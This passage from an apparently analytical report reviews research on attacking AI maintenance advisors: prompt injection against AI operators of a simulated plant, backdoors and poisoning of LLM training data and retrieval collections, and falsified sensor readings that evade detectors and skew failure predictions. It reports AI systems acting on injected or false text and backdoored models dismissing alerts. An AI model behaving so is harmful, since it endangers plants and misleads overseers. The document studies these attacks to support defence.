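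However, the small overlap is roughly what chance would produce. If the four models failed independently at the rates in the table, the probability of at least one failure in a session would be 1 − (0.913 × 0.886 × 0.886 × 0.879), or about 37%. At that rate, 55 sessions would have at least one failure, slightly more than the 50 observed, and all four models would almost never fail together. The researchers ran each model with only one random seed. To show that each model has its own stable weaknesses, they would have to replay the sessions several times with the same model and check whether it failed in the same sessions.

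A panel could still help, because independent mistakes seldom coincide. But it would also block a necessary action whenever a single model wrongly objected. This would add a new way for a maintenance advisor to miss a repair, and an attacker who wanted to prevent a repair would need to mislead only one model.

### Recorded attacks and fresh ones

The range of 8.7% to 12.1% for recorded attacks probably understates what a persistent attacker could achieve, because recorded messages can't adapt to the model's replies. In a larger experiment, the attacker wrote new messages for each run, and the plant lost a safety function in 23.7% of sessions with GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5, out of 574 sessions each. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate against recorded attacks, so which of these two models is safer depends on whether the attack is recorded or new.

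The way Lee and colleagues selected the recordings may explain part of the gap. They kept only sessions with at least three attacker messages, although nearly all successful attacks took three or fewer. This rule would have removed attacks that succeeded in one or two messages.

In the larger experiment, messages that falsely claimed authority worked best, succeeding 37.8% of the time against GPT-5.4 mini and 54.2% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Attempts to extract hidden information succeeded around 10% of the time against both. The attacks through the compromised AI assistant are the most relevant to maintenance advisors. When the attacker used it to push for a high-impact action, the plant lost a safety function in 28.1% of sessions with GPT-5.4 mini and 47.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. In these sessions, the attacker already controls the assistant, so the results show only how often AI operators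 act on its bad advice. Human operators might be more or less suspicious than the AI operators were.

The plant is simple, consisting of text and 14 process values, such as pressures and temperatures. The researchers say their results concern teamwork under attack, not reactor physics. A lost safety function means the plant is in an unsafe state but not yet damaged. A script with fixed rules played the human supervisor who had to approve high-impact actions. Unlike a person, the script can't become suspicious after repeated strange requests or approve something because it is tired.

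Lee and colleagues also don't report how often the AI operators lost a safety function without any attack. This omission could be serious because 94 of the 149 recorded sessions began with a small coolant leak, which is dangerous in itself. The published results for Gemma and Qwen suggest that the leak wasn't the main cause. Those two models lost a safety function at about the same rate whether the run began with a leak (21 of 188 runs) or in normal operation (14 of 110). Some of the losses may still have been mistakes that the operators would have made without an attack.

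In July 2025, the hobbyist veganmosfet showed in *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* that text planted in a document could lead a Claude model to switch on a pump in a mock-up of a Siemens control system. The scenario involved no real machinery and assumed that the engineer had already told the software to stop asking for confirmation.

### Safeguards that helped one model more than another

Lee and colleagues tested ten optional guardrails, including checks on who had sent a message, a second approval for important actions and a lock on critical alarms. With all ten on, the share of successful attacks fell from 27.1% to 20.2% for GPT-5.4 mini but rose from 36.4% to 38.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers think that the guardrails respond to formally structured requests but miss ordinary prose, which the Claude model wrote more often. The rise of two percentage points suggests that the guardrails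 did little to protect the Claude model, though it is too small to show that they did harm.

The results are more pronounced for the safety advisor, the fifth AI operator. The table shows the share of sessions in which the plant lost a safety function, without and with the advisor.

| Start of the session | Guardrails | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | None | 26.4% → 18.1% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
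| Normal operation | All ten | 20.8% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Coolant leak | None | 23.6% → 40.3% | 40.8% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | All ten | 29.2% → 29.2% | 44.4% → 33.3% |

The researchers emphasise the second row, where the safety advisor nearly eliminated losses for GPT-5.4 mini but seemed to make things worse for Claude Haiku 4.5. In their logs, the Claude-based advisor approved many requests from people falsely claiming authority, while the GPT-based one rejected the same requests.

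In the other three rows, the safety advisor reduced the Claude team's losses, but in the third of these it made the GPT team do much worse. These rows don't support the idea that a safety advisor helps one model and hurts the other. Averaged over all four rows, the share of sessions each team lost was about three percentage points lower with the advisor.

Each percentage is based on about 72 sessions. The drop from 20.8% to 1.4% means losses fell from 15 to one, which is unlikely to be chance. The Claude team's rise from 33.3% to 43.1% is only seven extra losses, which could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues say that the largest effects need confirmation with repeated runs. The data do show that an AI reviewer can be very useful in one situation and useless or harmful in another. A plant would have to test such a reviewer with the model it uses, and again whenever the vendor changes that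 model.

### Results for leading models

GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the small, cheap versions of their makers' models, and most of the models in the document experiment were also old or small. The leading models resist prompt injection much better in general tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

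In most of the contest's 41 scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden, so the model's final answer could not show that anything was wrong. In one scenario, an office version of suppression, a user asks for urgent emails, and the assistant marks a message about an important deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. Because participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

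Newer models do better still. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for 1,810 attacks selected from later rounds of the contest. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. The two Astra results are closer than they look, because if each attempt independently has a 0.6% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 15 succeeds is 1 − 0.994¹⁵, or about 9%.

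The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts against Anthropic's Opus 5 in a Gray Swan test, and no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's own software. These are company figures, and the companies may have used different safeguards and attacks, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. They do show that rates like those in the document experiment aren't typical of the best models in general tests.

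The software around the model also makes a large difference. VentureBeat reports that attackers succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8 in a coding environment without safeguards, and in 2.09% with them. In a browser, the figure without safeguards was 31%. A maintenance vendor that builds its own software around a leading model can't assume that attacks will succeed as rarely as they do in the model maker's best setup.

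Repeated attempts may be easier or harder in a plant than in a contest. Contest participants see the result and try again, whereas someone who inserts misleading text into a pump's manual may never learn what the advisor recommended. But the advisor may retrieve that text every time a planner asks about the pump, so a single insertion can have many chances to mislead it.

A more important difference is that the general tests mostly involve requests for actions a user would clearly reject, such as stealing data or making an unauthorised payment. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) measures attacks that alter the task itself instead of telling the model to abandon it. Without defences, these attacks succeeded in 11.1% of trials against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.2% against DeepSeek V3.1, with three other models in between. Spotlight, a prompt-based defence, reduced these rates only to 8.1% and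 22.1%. Sonnet 4.5 also completed 89.6% of its tasks under attack, compared with 98.9% without an attack.

Models seldom respond to misleading text by refusing to continue. In *INFUSE* (2026), another general test, no model refused more than 1.0% of the time. The average success rate was 19.6% according to an AI judge and 15.4% according to fixed rules, and this gap is another reason not to read too much into small differences between studies.

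Nobody has published a test of false facts in work orders on GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5. The attack would probably succeed far less than 97% of the time, since these models resist other attacks much better than the older models. Its success rate may well be higher than the few per cent in the general tests, because the Claude model in the document experiment also resisted nearly everything except false facts. Better resistance to planted instructions would solve only part of the problem, since a model that ignores them all can still repeat a false figure from its reference material.

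## Experiments with poisoned training data and reference material

An attacker can plant a false fact in an advisor long before a planner asks it anything. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. A vendor or plant may then fine-tune the model by training it further on maintenance records. The finished advisor also looks up information in stored documents. An attacker can poison any of these three sources, but each requires different access, and the plant can undo some of the damage much more easily than the rest.

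| What the attacker changes | Who could plausibly write to it | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's general training data | Anyone who can publish on the web | Until the maker trains a model without the false text |
| Plant or vendor records used for fine-tuning | Staff, contractors and vendors who write or label records | Until someone repeats the fine-tuning with clean records |
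| Stored documents | Suppliers, contractors, technicians and anyone else who can add or edit a file | Until someone finds and removes the false text |

Stored documents are usually the easiest for an attacker to reach. *Prescriptive Agents based on RAG for Automated Maintenance (PARAM)* (2025) describes an advisor that consults manufacturers' documentation, past maintenance cases and live web searches. With live search, a website's owner could influence the advice without anyone at the plant uploading a file.

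Staff can delete a false document in minutes once they know about it, but they may not find all its copies. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an advisor that draws on staff annotations and a growing knowledge base. If a false maintenance interval has already spread from a manual into work orders and technicians' notes, correcting the manual does not remove it from those records.

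### Poisoning the general training data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an impractical amount of text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns during training). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise.

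The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words), so 250 of them made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion tokens in the largest model's training data, or 0.00016%. Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

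This is strong evidence that size alone doesn't protect a model, but it doesn't show that an attacker could hide a fault in maintenance advice. Gibberish is simple for a model to learn, and it is easy to notice. A planner who gets a page of nonsense about pump A will ask again or call the vendor. To cause harm, the model would have to give plausible but wrong advice about certain machines and good advice about the rest. Souly and colleagues didn't test behavior that complicated, and they leave open whether teaching it to a model would take more poisoned documents.

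They also didn't test whether the gibberish behaviour survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the general training data of three models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data only to operate a computer through typed commands. The poisoning was meant to make the models respond to a trigger by issuing one fixed command that would run an attacker's program. When the trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When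 the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest model's rate was 10.5%.

These results make it hard to rely on later training to clean up a poisoned model. However, the poison made up 0.1% of the training data, or about 500,000 documents, which is 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the rate fell to 1.4% in a single training run. Planners also rarely ask the same question 32 times.

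The planted behaviour was always the same string of text. Hu and colleagues say it is an open question whether behaviours that can't be reduced to a memorised string would be as persistent. Making an advisor invent a new, convincing reason to postpone each repair would require planting such a behaviour. A false service interval for one model of pump is closer to a memorised string and might be easier to plant.

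The closest test of false specialist knowledge comes from medicine. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) examines models trained partly on medical misinformation. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system behind the research, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. The web contains far less about a particular industrial pump than about common diseases, so a handful of false pages could make up a large part of the training data about that pump. However, a well-designed advisor takes the pump's maintenance interval from the manual rather than from what the model learned in training.

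### A classifier that dismissed one user's alerts

The closest tested analogue to an advisor that ignores a failing machine comes from computer security. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a hypothetical security team at a critical infrastructure company that uses a language model to sort thousands of alerts and discard the harmless ones. The team then switches to a fine-tuned version with a better test score, unaware that someone has trained it to dismiss every alert about one user.

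The researchers wrote 1,000 artificial alerts about suspicious programs, 850 harmless and 150 malicious, and fine-tuned two small models to tell them apart. For the poisoned versions, they added 100 malicious alerts, all from the same user and labelled harmless. They then tested the models on another 100 malicious alerts from that user.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Correct on the general test | Target user's malicious alerts dismissed |
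|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Clean | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |

If we replace the user with pump A and the alerts with vibration warnings, this is the kind of suppression that human approval does little to prevent.

Poisoning accounts for only part of the 100% dismissal rates. The cleanly trained Qwen model already dismissed 71% of the target user's malicious alerts, so poisoning added 29 percentage points for Qwen, compared with 80 for Llama.

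A bigger problem with the general test is that a program could score well by calling every alert harmless. If the test alerts had the same mix as the full set, it would be right 85% of the time, and it would also dismiss all of the target user's alerts. The poisoned models' results were almost exactly the same. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how often these models dismissed malicious alerts from other users, so we can't tell from the published results whether the models learned to ignore one person or to call nearly everything harmless. Both would be dangerous, but the first would be harder to notice, because a team that checked for missed attacks would quickly spot a model that missed nearly all of them.

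The untrained models' scores have the same weakness in reverse. A program that called every alert malicious would score 15%, so the poisoned versions look like a big improvement mainly because the untrained models did so poorly.

The alerts were also much simpler than real ones, as the researchers acknowledge. All had the same structure, and the model only had to answer "harmless" or "malicious". The false examples made up about 9% of the poisoned dataset, a far larger share than in the experiments on general training data. A maintenance advisor would usually have other information about the pump, such as its repair history, which might contradict the learned bias.

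Any plant that fine-tunes a model on its own records risks teaching it bad habits, even without an attacker. If technicians have spent years closing a pump's warnings as "no fault found" without opening the pump, a model trained on those work orders may learn to dismiss the next warning too.

### One false document in a reference collection

Early experiments on poisoned reference collections gave the attacker a large advantage. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) describes PoisonedRAG as the first systematic attack of this kind. PoisonedRAG added five false passages for each question to the collection of a system that retrieved only five, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time. But when everything a model reads gives the same wrong answer, its repeating that answer tells us little about its judgement. A later attack, CorruptRAG, used a single false passage and still succeeded in at least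 95% of cases on a standard set of questions.

Both teams tested simple systems that retrieve some passages and write an answer. Korn compared this design with three others, using GPT-5-mini as the language model in all of them. The test used 921 factual questions and 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, to which Korn added one false passage per question. In one version, the false passage gave a wrong answer in ordinary prose. In the other, it was designed to make the system retrieve it and treat the correct sources as unreliable.

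The table gives the share of questions on which the false passage misled the system. It covers only questions that the system answered correctly without the passage and for which it retrieved the passage.

| System design | Ordinary false passage | Crafted false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieves ten passages and answers | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Searches repeatedly until it has enough evidence | 14.9% | 43.8% |
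| Gives each passage to a separate copy of the model, and the copies debate | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Works through about 2,600 passages with program code | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The design of the system therefore made a difference of nearly 58 percentage points with the same model. That is encouraging for plants, because a vendor can change how an advisor searches without waiting for a better model. The debating system is a poor choice despite its middling scores, because it failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of the questions even when nobody had tampered with the collection. Korn thinks differences from the original design may partly explain this failure.

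The best system may have done well because it compared sources more carefully, or just because 2,600 genuine passages outnumbered one false one. Korn's experiment can't separate these explanations. Wikipedia often repeats a fact in several articles, but in a plant, the correct interval for pump A's bearing may appear only in the pump's manual, so nothing would contradict an altered copy. Korn also kept only questions for which the correct passage was among the first ten results, so the systems always had a chance to find the right answer.

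Other features of the test probably exaggerate the risk. Each false passage was written for a known question, whereas an outsider would have to guess what planners ask. An ordinary false passage also reached the simple system only about 61.5% of the time. The results may not carry over to other models. *DenialRAG* (2026) compares five single-document attacks on eight models from four vendors and finds that their success depends strongly on the model and that no attack is best against all eight.

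The result for ordinary false passages may be the most useful one for plants. In this test, such passages misled the simple system about half the time when it retrieved them. An outdated manual is also a plausible document with a wrong answer in it, so a plant that keeps old revisions in its collection could get bad advice even without an attacker.

### A turbine and a power grid without a source

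*Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry*, a survey by Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026), describes two purported cases of poisoned industrial advisors. In the first, an aerospace company fine-tuned a language model on maintenance logs from several vendors. Manipulated entries in the logs supposedly led the model to play down turbine overheating alerts, and nobody noticed for a long time. In the second, a contractor altered a model at a smart-grid company so that it overloaded parts of the network whenever someone mentioned a certain region. A forensic audit supposedly uncovered the change.

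The survey names no company, date, place or investigator for either event, though these events would be the most important evidence in this field if they had happened. It compares the turbine manipulation to "real-world poisoning cases" discussed in "Qi et al., 2023", but its 178 references include no such work. It cites nothing about the grid event. Another example a few pages earlier begins with the word "Imagine", and most of the survey's examples of this kind have the same format, with a number and an unnamed company.

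The turbine and grid stories are reasonable illustrations, but they aren't real incidents and shouldn't be counted as cases of poisoning. The turbine story shows why it is risky to pool maintenance logs from many vendors without checking them. The grid story involves direct tampering with the model, which better checks on the logs wouldn't prevent.

### Keeping records and documents trustworthy

The most basic defence is to record provenance, meaning where each piece of information came from, who entered it and when. *Plant Memory* (2026) applies this to maintenance with a system that extracts facts from work orders and stores each one with its source and a note of whether a person has verified it. A planner can then trace an advisor's answer back to the work orders behind it. This makes a false entry easier to find and remove, but it won't stop one that looks right to the person verifying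 it.

Plants can't do the same for a model's general training data because they never see it. The model's maker can prefer trusted sources and filter out suspicious text, but Hu and colleagues point out that a filter would have to catch almost all the poison, since a small amount can be enough. Their most effective poison was also ordinary prose, which is hard for a filter to detect.

Plants can also put the advisor's documents through their existing change-approval procedure. One person proposes a new manual or notice, another compares it with the manufacturer's copy, and the plant keeps the previous version. The plant can then detect later edits with a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents. This doesn't work for an advisor with live web search, because nobody approves the pages it reads. For the few facts that matter most, such as test intervals for safety equipment, the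 plant can keep a separate approved list and have a program compare the advisor's answers with it. The medical study similarly checked a model's output against fixed relationships in a structured database.

Software that filters retrieved documents is less dependable. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran the same questions with clean and poisoned documents, with and without each defence. On 100 questions with one false passage each, a filter called TrustRAG seemed to give no net benefit, because it removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses but added it to 20 others. The researchers then read these 40 responses and found that 16 of the improvements were genuine, but only six of the new failures were. In the other 14, the system mentioned the false answer to question or reject it.

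Telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence increased the number of questions on which it endorsed the attacker's answer from 35 to 61 out of 100, according to an AI judge. Another defence, which looked for unusual retrieval scores, caught 59 of 60 bad answers when there was one false passage but none when there were five. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) notes that an earlier filter was of limited use on technical collections, the kind a plant has.

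### Testing the advisor for poisoning

A held-out test uses cases the model did not see in training. It is useful against poisoning only if the people who supply the training records can't influence the test and plant staff check more than the average score. If ten of 1,000 test cases are real faults in pump A, a model that misses all ten loses only one percentage point of accuracy. Reporting missed faults separately for each critical machine would expose this, and the same breakdown by user would have exposed the bias in Karlsen and Eilertsen's models.

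A held-out test can't reveal a backdoor if it doesn't contain the trigger. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Later training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), it reduced the rate of one planted behaviour from 100% to 40% in one model and to 49% in a smaller one.

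Comparing the advisor with an untouched model can reveal differences that nobody thought to test for. The plant gives both models the same cases, and a person reviews those where they disagree. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) tests methods that link sensors to machine faults without a language model, and these could also serve as a comparison.

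This method's reliability depends on the quality of the comparison model. Karlsen and Eilertsen's cleanly trained Llama model dismissed 20% of the target user's malicious alerts, so it would dismiss three in a row about 0.8% of the time if each dismissal is independent. A suspect model that did so would stand out. The clean Qwen model dismissed 71%, so even ten dismissals in a row would happen about 3% of the time without any poisoning. The untrained models would be useless for comparison because they disagreed with a good classifier about almost every harmless alert.

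The two models being compared also shouldn't share the training data under suspicion. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original can expose poisoned maintenance records, but if the poison was in the general training data, both models were trained on it. In that case a model from another maker is a better check, though the two makers may have collected some of the same web pages.

If a suspect passage is in a stored document, the plant can remove the passage and keep the model. Dahal and Xiong removed passages to find out which answers depended on the false text. Suppose the advisor recommends replacing pump A's bearing within two weeks, but recommends waiting six months when a particular service notice is included. A planner should then call the manufacturer to ask whether the notice is genuine.

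## Experiments with falsified sensor readings and alarms

A planner can call the manufacturer to check a doubtful service notice, but will usually check a doubtful vibration reading against another reading first, which helps only if the attacker hasn't changed that one too. Researchers have tested false readings on power grids, models that predict remaining useful life (RUL), detectors that monitor water plants, and models of a nuclear heat exchanger. Most of these experiments measured only the error in a computed value. One traced the error through to a maintenance recommendation, and none measured physical damage.

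### Two gauges that agree

Suppose a pump has two pressure gauges on its outlet, and a program raises an alarm if they differ by more than 0.2 bar. The pump should deliver 5 bar, but wear has reduced this to 3. If an attacker makes only one gauge read 5, the gauges differ by 2 bar and the alarm sounds, but it doesn't sound if the attacker makes both read 5. More generally, if the true readings are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the attacker adds the same amount *c* to both, the difference is (*p*₁ + *c*) − (*p*₂ + *c*) = *p*₁ − *p*₂, so the check gives the same result however large *c* is.

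Adding gauges helps only if the attacker can't reach them. An instrument on a separate circuit would be more useful, as at Natanz. For example, a power meter on the pump's motor could reveal wear, because a worn pump usually draws a different amount of power.

Power grids have the same problem on a larger scale. Operators can't measure everything directly, so software estimates the grid's state (essentially the voltages at all its connection points) from many measurements. Engineers call this state estimation. In its simplified form, the measurements *z* depend on the state *x* through a known matrix *H*, plus some noise *e*:

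*z* = *Hx* + *e*

The software finds the estimate *x̂* that best fits the measurements *z*, then examines the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, the part of the measurements that the estimate can't explain. One broken meter usually leaves a large residual, so the operators know that something is wrong. Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed in 2009 that an attacker who knows *H* can change measurements together without changing the residual, so this check misses the attack (summarised in Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*). The false measurements then fit another state that the grid could have been in, so readings that agree with each other may not describe the equipment's actual state.

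The attacker needs to know the grid's configuration and to control enough of the measurements. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) relaxes the first condition, as its title indicates. The result also helps defenders. Chebolu and colleagues describe later research on which measurements an operator must protect to rule out undetectable changes.

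Their own experiment applied the idea to machine maintenance, using recordings from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. One program predicted the condition of the rig's cooler, valve, pump and accumulator (a pressure reservoir), and a detector looked for readings that were inconsistent with each other. The detector flagged 82.8% of random changes to a single channel. The researchers then paired groups of one to four channels with individual components. In 64.7% of these pairings, a small coordinated change to the channels could alter the component's predicted condition with almost no effect on the detector.

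The detector could be evaded so often because it checked only eight combinations of the readings, while an attacker with four channels could make eight adjustments. A version that checked all 85 combinations could not be evaded this way. Chebolu and colleagues also searched for cases in which a part appeared healthier than it was and no alarm sounded, and confirmed 94 in 680. They assumed an attacker who knew both programs, and they altered the recordings after they were made, so this is evidence of a wrong diagnosis on real data but not of a missed repair.

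### NASA's simulated engines

Most of the experiments on RUL models use data that NASA researchers generated with C-MAPSS, a program that simulates turbofan aircraft engines. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) describe four sets with 709 training engines in total and 21 sensors per engine. Each training engine develops a fault and runs until it fails. The models predict an engine's remaining life in cycles, which are roughly flights.

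The most popular set, FD001, is also the simplest. According to *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026), it has one type of fault, in the high-pressure compressor, and covers only sea-level conditions. It contains 100 engines for training and 100 for testing. The test engines' records stop before failure, and NASA supplies their true remaining life so that researchers can check predictions.

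Companies try to repair machines before they fail, so complete records of real failures are scarce and simulated data are useful. But the simulated engines have no missing readings or mid-life repairs. A model for a plant's pumps would have to handle both, and would probably make more mistakes even without an attack. We also can't treat several papers on FD001 as independent confirmations, since they test the same 100 engines.

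*On Adversarial Vulnerability of PHM algorithms* demonstrates attacks on two real-world applications of software that monitors equipment health, which is some evidence that the weakness isn't limited to NASA's simulator. It is still unknown how large the errors would be on a particular pump.

### One small disturbance for every engine

*False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning* (Mode, Calyam and Hoque, 2019) showed that false data on a few turbofan sensors could strongly distort the engine's predicted life. A follow-up, *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020), did the same with very small, calculated changes to the readings. The attacker had to calculate a new change for each set of readings, however, so the attack required continuous access to the live data.

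In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based Prognostics*, Basak, Rathore and colleagues (2021) prepared one fixed disturbance in advance and added it to the readings of every FD001 test engine. They scaled each sensor's readings to a range of 0 to 1 and limited the change to 0.01. On a vibration sensor with a range of 0 to 10 millimetres per second, that limit would be 0.1 millimetres per second, too small to notice on a graph.

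The aim was suppression, so the researchers counted the attack as successful when the model predicted at least 10% more life than the engine had left. They tested two kinds of neural network, LSTM and GRU. The table shows how often the predictions were too high by this standard.

| Model | No attack | Disturbance prepared on the same model | Disturbance prepared on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
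| LSTM | 28.4% | 86.9% | 85.1% |
| GRU | 20.9% | 81.5% | 81.3% |

Even without the attack, the models were too optimistic in more than a fifth of cases, so the attack added about 60 percentage points. The last column suggests that an attacker can develop the attack on a substitute model without seeing the plant's own. But both models were trained on data from the same NASA engines, and an outsider would rarely have the plant's training data.

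The 10% standard is also lenient toward the attacker. If an engine has 20 cycles left, a prediction of 22 counts as a success but would seldom change anyone's plans. The average error is more informative. For the LSTM model, it rose from 14.7% to 48.3% of the true remaining life, which could easily move a repair past the failure date. Basak and colleagues measured only the prediction error and did not test how a planner or an advisor would act on the wrong predictions.

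In *RobustPdM*, Kundu, Siddique and colleagues (2023) allowed changes of up to 0.3 on normalised readings. If they scaled the readings as Basak and colleagues did, this limit was 30 times as high as in Basak's study, and an engineer might notice changes that large, although Kundu and colleagues consider them hard to detect. They used 37 FD001 engines with long records. Under the strongest attack, the typical error of four models rose from about 6–8 cycles to about 41–45 cycles.

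The attacks could raise or lower the predictions. For one engine, the predicted life rose from 125 cycles to as much as 250, and for another it fell from 132 to as little as 70. In a third case, one model's predictions stayed almost flat for more than 100 cycles while the engine wore out, so a planner relying on them would have thought the engine was healthy.

### Retraining and attackers who adapt

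Developers can retrain a model on altered readings paired with the correct answers, so that it learns to ignore the alterations. After Kundu and colleagues used their version of this retraining, attacks added only 0.3 to 1.8 cycles of error, and the error on ordinary data grew by no more than 3.4%. But they made the test attacks with the same methods they used to alter the training readings, and a real attacker might use different ones.

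In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) tested retraining against an attacker who adapts. Their paper is mainly about a safeguard between the model and the plant, but it also includes results without the safeguard. They applied a fixed disturbance of the kind Basak and colleagues introduced to all 100 FD001 test engines. It changed the predicted life by an average of 65.3 cycles, more than half of the 125-cycle maximum in their data. The disturbance made healthy engines appear close to failure, so it produced false alarms rather than suppressing alarms.

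Without a defence, the disturbance led to an urgent maintenance decision for 70.2% of the readings from healthy engines. Retraining reduced this to 3.7%. When the attacker knew the retrained model and calculated a new disturbance for it, the rate rose to 48.5%. Retraining therefore protects well against a known attack but much less against someone who has a copy of the retrained model, which is a reason to keep the model confidential.

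The exact percentages may not be reliable. The published rule triggers immediate maintenance only if the top of the prediction's uncertainty range is below 25 cycles. The top is 27.9 cycles above the prediction, so the model would have to predict a negative remaining life to meet this condition. Arunkumar and colleagues probably used a different rule when they counted the false alarms, perhaps based on the prediction alone. The average shift of 65.3 cycles is the safer figure to use because it doesn't depend on the rule.

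Falsified readings can also exploit a weakness that an attacker planted during training. Mitra and colleagues simulated several aircraft operators training a model together without sharing their data. One dishonest operator taught the model to misreport faults whenever the sensor values matched a certain pattern. The attack succeeded 94.9% of the time, with no statistically significant change in accuracy on normal data.

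### Detectors at experimental water plants

Some AI systems monitor sensor readings for signs of an attack or a fault. One common type learns to compress normal readings and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar patterns badly, so a large gap between the readings and their rebuilt versions triggers an alarm. Researchers often test such detectors with data from two small working water plants built for experiments, SWaT, which treats water, and WADI, which distributes it.

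Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, asked how many sensors an attacker would need to control to hide a disturbance from this type of detector. On the WADI data, changing the readings from four of the 82 sensors reduced the detector's recall, the share of abnormal readings it flagged, from 0.68 to 0.12.

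Replaying old normal readings, as Stuxnet did, worked much less well. A replay led to more alarms unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the readings, or about 78 of WADI's 82 sensors, because the replayed values no longer matched the genuine ones. For example, a recorded tank level might stay constant while a genuine flow meter shows water flowing in. The two-gauge problem is therefore less hopeless in a plant with many related sensors, if the attacker can't calculate values that fit together.

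Erba and colleagues assumed that the attacker was inside the control network and could change messages between the controllers and the central computer. In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker also knew exactly how the detector worked; in a weaker version, the attacker knew only its general type and learned normal behaviour by watching the plant's data. The researchers also ran the attacks live on an industrial testbed, where their software calculated false values within milliseconds. The live test is better evidence that such an attack is feasible than any experiment on recorded engine data.

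The experiment measured the absence of an alarm. Separate attacks on the equipment caused the disturbances in the data, so the experiment shows that false readings can hide physical interference but not that they can cause it.

*Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019) describes a similar effect at SWaT, where altered readings brought the mismatch on all sensors below the alarm thresholds. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) uses altered SWaT data to train more robust detectors. This remedy resembles retraining an RUL model, so an attacker who adapts may get around it too.

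### A model of a nuclear heat exchanger

Engineers are developing AI models that replace slow physics simulations in digital twins, which are computer copies of working equipment. These models use a limited number of measurements to predict conditions throughout the equipment, including places sensors can't reach. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models on a simulated heat exchanger of a kind relevant to advanced nuclear reactors. Each model used 102 inputs to predict pressure and velocity at 3,977 points. The inputs were the speed and temperature of the fluid at the inlet and the heat flowing in at 100 points along the wall.

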